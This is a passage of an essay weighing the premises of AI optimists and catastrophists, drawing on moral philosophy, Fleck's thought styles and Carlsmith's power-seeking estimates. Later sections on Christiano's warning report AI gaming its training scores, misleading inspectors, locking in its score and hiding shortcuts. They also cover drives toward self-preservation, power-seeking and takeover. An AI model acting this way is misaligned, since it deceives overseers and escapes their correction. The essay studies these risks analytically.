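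Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* concludes that the two men don't oppose building superintelligence and don't care whether our species goes extinct. The first claim is right if it means building superintelligence one day. The second is hard to believe, since they want governments to halt a whole industry so that nobody dies. In his remark, Yudkowsky expresses a wish to reach the galaxies, but he doesn't add up the lives that could fit into them.

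### People who might never exist

Many philosophers think the 10³⁸ lives aren't a loss, because nobody loses them. Unlike a bad childhood, never having been conceived leaves nobody with a complaint. Jan Narveson argued in 1973 that morality is about making people happy and is neutral about creating more happy people. This is the *person-affecting* view, and on its strictest version one act can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody.

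The view avoids an awkward result of adding up the value of lives. Suppose one world has ten billion people with wonderful lives, worth 100 each, for a total of one trillion. Another has two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, worth 1 each, for a total of two trillion. Anyone who wants the largest total must prefer the second world. Derek Parfit, who made the problem famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

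Parfit also found the main difficulty for the person-affecting view, the *non-identity problem*. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste cheaply, and it leaks in two hundred years and makes people ill. The cheap policy also affects the economy, and so where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. After two hundred years, no one alive would have existed under the safer policy. If their lives are still worth living, the cheap policy wasn't worse for any of them, and a strict person-affecting view gives no reason to object to it. In a footnote to the 2003 paper, Bostrom accepts that on this view our actions typically can't make future people better or worse off, since different actions lead to different people.

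Hardly anyone would say that the leak doesn't matter. A more moderate view is that we should make sure that whoever lives in the future lives well, but have no duty to make sure that many people live. On this view the leak is wrong, but no one has to fill the Virgo Supercluster with people. The view runs into trouble when a choice changes both how many people there will be and how well they will live. Parfit spent decades looking for a theory that handled every such case and never found one that satisfied him. His failure is a reason to distrust any exact sum over possible people, including one that leaves most of them out.

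### Goods without a common scale

Joseph Raz objected to the idea that all values can be measured on one scale. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he called two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equal. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may be in this position, like the woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

Raz thought that refusing some comparisons is part of having certain goods at all. A man who would name a price for giving up a friend has misunderstood what a friend is, and his price doesn't measure how much he values the friendship. Elizabeth Anderson developed a similar argument in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). Using a hammer, admiring a painting, respecting a stranger and loving a child are different ways of valuing something. A parent who loved a child only as a container of well-being should be willing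 to exchange that child for one who contained slightly more.

Bostrom anticipated this objection in 2003. He allowed that value might include friendship, beauty and noble character, and that some of these might stop growing as the population rises. He argued that as long as one important part of value keeps growing with the number of people, it will eventually outweigh everything else. But it can do so only if there is a rate at which more of one good makes up for less of another, and Raz denies that there is.

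The usual reply to Raz is that people have to choose anyway. A city council that chooses between funding a dialysis unit and a concert hall has compared them, whatever the councillors say about incommensurable goods. That is true, but Ruth Chang, who edited *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997), argues that we can compare things without a unit, as people do when they judge Mozart more creative than a hopeless painter. Councillors can judge that dialysis matters more here, this year, without knowing how many concerts are worth as much as treating one kidney patient. They would need such an exchange rate before they could multiply anything by 10³⁸.

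Some alignment researchers have taken up these ideas. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which cites Chang's collection, proposes "thick models of value" for AI and institutions, partly to separate lasting values from passing wants.

### Relationships

Bostrom adds up the value that each individual contributes. Some African and Chinese philosophers would say that starting with individuals already leaves out most of what is valuable.

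*Ubuntu* is a southern African idea that people often explain with the saying "a person is a person through other persons". In 2007 the philosopher Thaddeus Metz turned it into a moral theory on which an act is right to the extent that it produces harmony. People live in harmony when they think of themselves as "we" and care about each other's good. An employer who thinks of the staff as family but underpays them fails at this, and so does a rich man who sends money to strangers but avoids his neighbors. On this view, a supercluster full of people who each lived happily alone in a simulation would contain very little of value.

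The obvious answer is to simulate them together. Relationships can be counted too, and the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of people. Ten people can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. So anyone who wanted the most relationships would have even more reason to fill space with people. In later work, Metz avoids this conclusion by asking people to respect one another's capacity for such relationships rather than to produce as many as possible. That seems closer to how friendship works. A woman who dropped all her friends to run a club where strangers made twice as many friends would be doing something useful, but she wouldn't be a good friend.

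Confucian role ethics, as Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont present it, goes further and denies that there is an individual to count apart from the person's roles. Without her roles as daughter, teacher and neighbor, there is no person left. In the *Analects*, a governor boasts of a man so upright that he reported his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that in his country fathers and sons cover for each other. That answer may be unfair to the sheep's owner, and such partiality is the main weakness of role ethics when a decision affects billions of strangers.

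Chinese philosophers argued about something like Bostrom's sum more than two thousand years ago. The followers of Mozi held that people should care for everyone equally, and judged policies by whether they made the state richer, more orderly and more populous. Mencius, a Confucian, said that caring for everyone equally amounts to having no father. People who don't exist yet aren't anyone's children or neighbors, so they have a weak claim on a Confucian. But Mencius also thought that leaving no descendants was the worst way to fail one's parents, so a Confucian could oppose human extinction on behalf of the ancestors.

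### Dignity

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on the human person in the age of AI, Pope Leo XIV (2026) writes that artificial intelligences have no body, don't experience joy or pain, and don't know from within what love or friendship means. If this is also true of simulated people, Bostrom can't count his 10³⁸ lives, only the biological settlers. This alone wouldn't change his advice about speed and safety, because the number of lives cancels out.

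A deeper disagreement is about what a person is worth. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), an address to AI scientists and others on October 30, Leo XIV warned that someone whose name goes on a list of suspects risks becoming a mere piece of data. He also said that people who see AI as a race may look only at the finishing line and forget those left behind. Catholics hold that every person has the same dignity, whatever they can do and however long they have left, and a 2024 Vatican declaration calls that dignity infinite. Adding one infinite amount to another doesn't make a larger one, so creating two people can't make up for killing one. Immanuel Kant made a similar point without the theology when he argued that a person has no equivalent, unlike a thing with a price, which can be replaced by something equivalent.

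Numbers still seem to matter sometimes. A lifeboat that can reach either five people or one should surely go to the five. A Catholic can agree because each of the five has a claim to rescue, without believing that five people have more dignity than one. But an AI that killed 97 people so that three could live for 1,400 years would be doing something much closer to killing one person to save five, which nobody in the lifeboat case does. Leo XIV doesn't dismiss the hope of cures either. He says justice now includes access to the benefits of innovation, and treatment is his first example.

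### What preferences leave out

Engineers who want an AI to do good usually start from what people prefer, not from a count of lives. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) identifies two common assumptions: that an AI serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible, and that an AI serving many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

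Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that preferences are the basis of ethics. A smoker may want a cigarette now and also wish she didn't. Her choices show that she smoked, but not which of the two desires she would defend if asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI should instead meet standards suited to its role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A Confucian might approve of basing standards on roles, but a liberal might worry that once an AI stops going by what people want, somebody else will decide what is good for them. It therefore matters a lot who takes part in the negotiation.

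The most rigorous defence of adding preferences is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. He assumed that a society and each of its members have preferences that fit the expected utility formula, and that the society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. He proved that the society must then rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

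The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Suppose Ann and Ben share a flat. Ann gives a warm living room 10 and a cool one 0, while Ben gives the warm room 0 and the cool one 6, so the warm room wins by 10 to 6. Doubling Ben's numbers wouldn't change any of his choices, but the cool room would then win by 12 to 10. Nothing in Ben's behavior shows which numbers are correct, so someone has to decide how much his comfort counts against Ann's. Fleck would have called that decision an active element. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of people, so it can't settle whether Ann and Ben should have children, or whether a civilization should make 10³⁸ more people.

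### Objecting to extinction without the galaxies

Catastrophists can stop adding up the value of future lives across the cosmos and still keep most of their argument. An AI that killed everyone would kill eight billion people who want to live, and it would wrong each of them regardless of how we count people who don't exist yet.

Extinction would also ruin much of what the living care about. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives but the world will end thirty days after they die. He expects that many people would lose interest in cancer research or in writing novels, even though their own lives would be no shorter. If he is right, people need humanity to have a future in order to value what they do now, but they don't need that future to contain as many people as possible.

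Counting possible people makes a practical difference when the risk is very small. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so someone who counts only the living would accept that risk to get a cure a year sooner. Under the 2003 sum, avoiding the same risk would justify a delay of a thousand years.

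Both sides in the forecasters' eight-week argument put the danger far above one in a million. Even the median sceptic's final estimate of 0.12%, if it referred only to extinction, would mean nearly ten million expected deaths, which should concern even people who have never thought about future populations in the Virgo Supercluster.

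## Whether a shared premise is a mistaken one

Optimists and catastrophists may agree about superintelligence because they have looked at the same machines and understood them correctly. If so, tracing their agreement to a 1990s mailing list only explains how they came to hold a true belief. Two surgeons who argue about whether to remove an appendix likewise both assume that the patient has one. They learned this from the same anatomy books, and it is nearly always true.

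### What the history of a belief can show

The *genetic fallacy* is rejecting a belief because of where it came from. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains why this is usually a mistake. Learning that a friend got a belief from wishful thinking or a magic eight-ball removes a reason to share it but gives us no reason to think it false, since even an eight-ball is right half the time. A belief's origin counts against it only if that origin produces more false beliefs than true ones, as when teenagers believe the opposite of everything their parents do.

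The history of a shared premise matters more when someone treats the agreement as evidence for it. One such argument is that superintelligence must be a serious prospect because even AI optimists and catastrophists agree that it is coming. Klement describes arguments of this type, which infer that a belief is true because its truth would best explain why people hold it. A critic can fairly respond by offering a better explanation of why people hold the belief.

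Suppose a premise has an even chance of being true, and each camp accepts 80% of true premises and 20% of false ones. If the camps judge independently, both will accept a true premise 64% of the time and a false one 4% of the time, so their agreement raises its probability to 94%. If one camp copied the premise from the other, their agreement counts as a single opinion and raises the probability only to 80%. If both got it from films that would have shown the same thing whether or not it was true, the probability stays at 50%. Their shared history can remove the support that agreement seemed to give, but it doesn't make the premise less likely than it was before.

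Some of the agreement does come from people outside the shared history. The sceptical forecasters in Rosenberg and colleagues' study mostly expected AI to outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, and Geoffrey Hinton came to fear AI after decades in university laboratories. Their opinions should count for more than that of another reader of *Superintelligence*. The agreement of e/acc's founders is weaker evidence than it might seem. They despised the catastrophists and had every reason to look for mistakes in their reasoning, but their own movement depended on the premise that superintelligence was coming.

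Yudkowsky wrote about this problem in *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008). The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but chemists have since confirmed it so thoroughly that the dream doesn't matter. When the evidence is less clear, Yudkowsky recommends that people doubt everything they learned from a source they no longer trust, and be very suspicious if all of it still seems right. He had stopped trusting his teenage self, who wanted to reach the Singularity as fast as possible, but he kept much of his teenage forecast, so by his own rule it deserved fresh doubt. He has argued for the forecast for many years since, and the evidence that AI now speeds up AI research supports part of it, but nobody has confirmed all of it as thoroughly as chemists confirmed the benzene ring.

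### Premises that people defended openly

Some of the premises were stated openly. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers set out the argument for an intelligence explosion in numbered steps and anticipated the objection that intelligence isn't one thing. He argued that the explosion needs only some ability that AI systems can use to build successors with more of it, such as skill at designing AI. If other abilities that people care about, such as skill at chemistry, grow along with it, the conclusion still follows. This replaces the premise of one general intelligence with the weaker premise that these abilities are correlated, which the test scores of existing models support to some extent.

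Steve Omohundro was also more careful than people who repeat the argument tend to be. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he described the drives for resources and self-preservation as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered whether people could avoid creating an agent by building AI as a tool. He answered that even a program nobody meant to be an agent may find a plan its makers would never have allowed, if it searches widely enough for ways to do a task.

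Joe Carlsmith went furthest, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He divided the argument into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the ones before it were true:

1. By 2070, people will be able to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its situation, and will be able to afford it: 65%.
2. They will have strong incentives to build and use it: 80%.
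3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but look attractive: 40%.
4. Some of these systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage: 65%.
5. This will grow until humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Carlsmith's estimates multiply to about 5%, though he later raised his total to more than 10%. A reader persuaded by Drexler that collections of services can do the work of agents might give the second step 20%, which would lower the total from 5% to about 1.3%. A weakness of this method is that a critic can make almost any conclusion look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. But it does let readers who disagree with Carlsmith identify which step they dispute.

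Writers have argued at length that intelligence can be used to create more intelligence, that capable agents have reasons to gather resources, and that value adds up across future people. They have argued less often, and mostly in response to critics, that intelligence brings power and that AI will be a being in its own right. They have mostly assumed that a mind divides neatly into goals and the means to reach them, and that its goals will have no natural stopping point. The theorems about money pumps don't rule out goals with a stopping point, since a perfectly consistent agent could want only one cup of coffee.

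Most of these defences come from catastrophists or from philosophers who took the catastrophists' worries seriously. Optimists have seldom argued for the same premises at this length, apart from e/acc's appeal to physics. This fits Fleck's account of inner and outer circles, since people further out may absorb a premise without its defence and find it obvious. Many of Field's respondents seem to have picked up the idea of self-preserving machines this way.

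### The critics' own thought style

Critics of both camps also hold assumptions that seem obvious to them. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that their thesis seems "almost tautological" to many readers because these readers already share its view of how technology affects society, "albeit implicitly". They add that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. They also say that people in charge of AI strategy in various industries found that their essay supported those people's intuitions, but Fleck warned experts against treating their readers' agreement as proof.

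Narayanan and Kapoor's view depends heavily on the comparison they choose. If AI is like electricity and the internet, history suggests decades of slow adoption. If AI systems can increasingly do the work of adopting AI, by redesigning a company's procedures or training its staff, the history of electricity is a much poorer guide. *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes the Roman poet Lucretius, who wrote that a little river looks mighty to someone who has never seen a larger one. It also argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions rather than the technology they are adopting. Both points are fair, but neither shows how large a change AI will bring.

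The two sides even disagree about what has already happened. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Netflix or Spotify. Narayanan and Kapoor object that Netflix required a subscription and Spotify was initially invitation-only. They prefer to look at the use of OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason before they answer. Almost a year after the release of these models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Both figures can be correct, since the first measures how many people have tried the chatbot and the second measures how many use its best features. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that each side seems to become more certain as more evidence comes out.

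They are unusually frank about what would follow if they were wrong. They think their view is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong, because its parts are tightly connected.

### Whether this makes every view equally good

If the critics also have a thought style, it might seem that nobody can say who is right. In 1937, the philosopher Izydora Dąmbska raised a related objection to Fleck's claim that only people with the same or similar thought styles can understand each other. Jarnicki (2016), in *The beginnings of the reception of Ludwik Fleck’s ideas in Polish (1936-1989)*, quotes her answer that even the most inspired prophet or mystic finds a common language with a sober scientist in everyday life. Fleck replied that they can do so only if they share an everyday milieu, and that they are then thinking as members of that collective. He said that a Brahmin and a European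 intellectual would not find common ground even about eating.

The reply was clever but dangerous for Fleck's theory, because if he could credit every successful conversation to a collective that the speakers must have shared, no conversation could count against it.

*Conventionalism vs Relativism* (Dąmbska, 1938), which doesn't mention Fleck, argues against relativism. Suppose someone says that every true statement is only relatively true, meaning true in some circumstances and false in others. If "true" means absolutely true, the speaker has contradicted themselves. If it means relatively true, they have said only that relatively true statements are relatively true. Dąmbska instead defended *conventionalism*, the view that changing a convention changes the question as well as the answer. For example, two people may give different answers when asked whether AI is more intelligent than people,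 because one judges intelligence by the ability to prove theorems and the other by the ability to look after toddlers. This doesn't make truth relative, because they are answering different questions that are worded the same way.

Fleck defended himself in much the same way. He wrote that he was "not claiming that the alchemistic gold was the real gold in our sense" (translated in Seidel's *Relativism or Relationism?*, 2011). Seidel compares this with the *relationism* of the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who held that people can state a truth only in relation to some framework. Mannheim thought this looks like relativism only to someone who still expects truth without a framework. Seidel thinks this is what Fleck meant, but is inclined to side with the critics of such views.

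Binney (2023), in *Ludwik Fleck’s reasonable relativism about science*, accepts that Fleck was a relativist but denies that this relativism lets people believe whatever they like. He compares a fact to the resistance of a trampoline. Unlike a bridge, which stays up after its builders change their minds, a trampoline pushes back only while someone is jumping on it. How it pushes back depends on how they jump, but they can't decide how hard it will push. Similarly, serologists had to decide what counted as syphilis before they could ask whether the Wassermann test detected it, but once they had decided, they couldn't choose the answer.

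On Binney's reading, some thought styles may be equally good, but others fail because their members claim a resistance that isn't there. He doesn't think anyone can rank all the successful styles from a neutral position, since people may want different things from their knowledge. So we can treat the camps and their critics symmetrically, by asking what each assumes and what could surprise it, without expecting them to do equally well.

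According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fleck said that myths contain few passive elements, while science tries to include as many as it can. Barnett and colleagues draw a similar contrast when they call Yudkowsky and Soares's method closer to theology than to science. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee how easy it would be to make language models friendly, and now describe their theory as having always been compatible with this. The criticism has some force, but Yudkowsky and Soares are arguing about machines more powerful than any that exist, and they can't wait for data from those machines before making their argument.

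By this standard, people on several sides have done some things right, and each side was better at predicting what it had spent more time studying. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on *AI 2027*, published a forecast in 2021 of the next five years. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about its effects on society mostly got the direction wrong, and he has conceded the second point. Narayanan and Kapoor were themselves surprised when AI began making mathematical discoveries years before they expected it to do new science.

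### Losing control without a scheming machine

A catastrophist could give up most of the disputed premises and still expect people to lose control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues this from the observation that economies, governments and cultures have mostly served people because they needed people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do this work more cheaply, companies and governments that replace people will tend to outcompete those that don't.

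People would then lose influence as well as jobs. Workers can't strike if nobody needs their labor, and a government that collects its taxes from automated companies has less to fear from its citizens. These losses would make each other worse, because companies that no longer depended on people could spend their profits on changing the law, and the new laws could make it easier to replace more people. All of this could happen even if no AI hid its intentions and each one did exactly what its owner asked.

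This argument requires AI to become good enough to replace people in nearly all the jobs that give them influence, and it requires anyone who keeps employing people to be at a competitive disadvantage. It doesn't require a sudden explosion of intelligence or a machine with one fixed goal. It also doesn't require a single general intelligence, because specialized services could each replace a different kind of worker.

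Its least secure premise is that institutions serve people mainly because they need people's work. Rich countries spend a great deal on pensioners, who do little paid work, though pensioners can vote and most have relatives who work. Norway's government earns huge sums from oil and still responds to its citizens, but Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and several oil states that weren't democracies still aren't. These examples suggest that strong institutions can outlast people's economic usefulness for some time, but we can't infer from them what would happen if almost everyone stopped working at once.

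### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, warned in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that training makes AI good at whatever people can measure, which may not be what they want. For example, it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime. He thought that people might slowly lose the ability to steer society as such systems made more of its decisions, or that some systems might learn to seek influence and then seize control.

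If an AI that answers complaints for a care home is scored only on the number of complaints, training will reward it for either improving the home or making it hard to complain. The AI doesn't need any aim outside its work to learn the second method. A more capable AI might find that it could also mislead the inspectors, and a very capable one might make sure that nobody could ever change its score.

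A good deal of evidence supports the first part of this worry. Google's accidental experiment produced a model that took shortcuts and stopped mentioning them. Even Barnett and colleagues, who want AI to advance quickly, count this kind of cheating and flattering users among "the most plausible future risks from AI". They deny that these risks amount to a catastrophe, arguing that developers can notice such problems and correct them in the next version.

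Cheating on scores could lead to a takeover only if models also became able to overpower the people who grade them, and if their gaming of scores extended to overpowering them. Someone who rejected these further steps could still accept that training AI on flawed scores will produce AI that is good at exploiting the flaws, and could fear what happens when hospitals and armies rely on it.

### An ordinary case for optimism

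Optimists also have an argument that doesn't depend on superintelligence. About 62 million people die each year. If AI helped doctors prevent one in a hundred of these deaths, it would save about 620,000 people a year, roughly as many as malaria kills. A small increase in economic growth would also matter. If average income grows 2% a year, it will be 1.81 times its present level after thirty years. If AI added half a percentage point to that growth, income would be 2.10 times its present level, about 16% higher than without AI's contribution.

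These figures are only illustrations, but a useful general-purpose technology would be enough to produce them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have profound effects of this kind. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. They think this is sensible, because even an unreliable AI can help a doctor catch mistakes. But they also point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are well known.

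A narrower version of Andreessen's complaint that delay leads to deaths still applies here. If a hospital could prevent deaths with a program that already exists, people die each year because it waits. But this complaint is about hospitals, regulators and budgets, and it gives a company no reason to train a machine far more capable than any person. A modest optimist could support a halt to such training as long as people could still improve ordinary medical software.

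Someone who believes only this is not an optimist as defined at the start, because they needn't expect superintelligence or want it. But one of the two outcomes that catastrophists fear, people permanently losing power, could still happen if Kulveit and colleagues are right.

### What remains without each premise

In the table, the strong optimist wants superintelligence soon, to end ageing and build a civilization among the stars. The modest optimist wants ordinary gains in health and income. The strong catastrophist expects a superintelligence to kill everyone, and the modest catastrophist expects people to lose control gradually.

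| If this premise is false | Strong optimist | Modest optimist | Strong catastrophist | Modest catastrophist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is one general quantity that confers power | Great advances in some fields, perhaps none against ageing | Unaffected | An AI may lack a skill it needs to take over | Holds if specialized systems can replace most workers |
| Intelligence feeds on itself | Still possible, but much later | Unaffected | Still possible, with more time to prevent it | Holds, but more slowly |
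| A mind is a goal plus the means to reach it | Possible if people direct the work | Unaffected | Loses its main reason to expect a takeover | Unaffected |
| AI is a separate being | Holds if AI services can do the same work | Unaffected | Fails unless somebody builds an agent | Unaffected |
| To do well is to maximize | The cures remain, but not endless growth | Unaffected | An AI may stop when it has enough | Holds if competition continues |
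| Value can be added up | Future people no longer make up for deaths now | Holds if people can still weigh benefits against harms | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The modest conclusions survive so well partly because they claim less. They also have premises of their own that aren't in the table. The modest optimist assumes that the benefits of AI will reach most people and won't be outweighed by fraud, unemployment or new weapons. The modest catastrophist assumes that people won't use the votes they still have to protect themselves while there is time.

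Both could be right. In the future Kulveit and colleagues fear, the economy may keep growing for years while people's influence shrinks. An AI could save a woman's life by finding her cancer early, and she could live to ninety in a country whose government no longer needs her work, taxes or consent.
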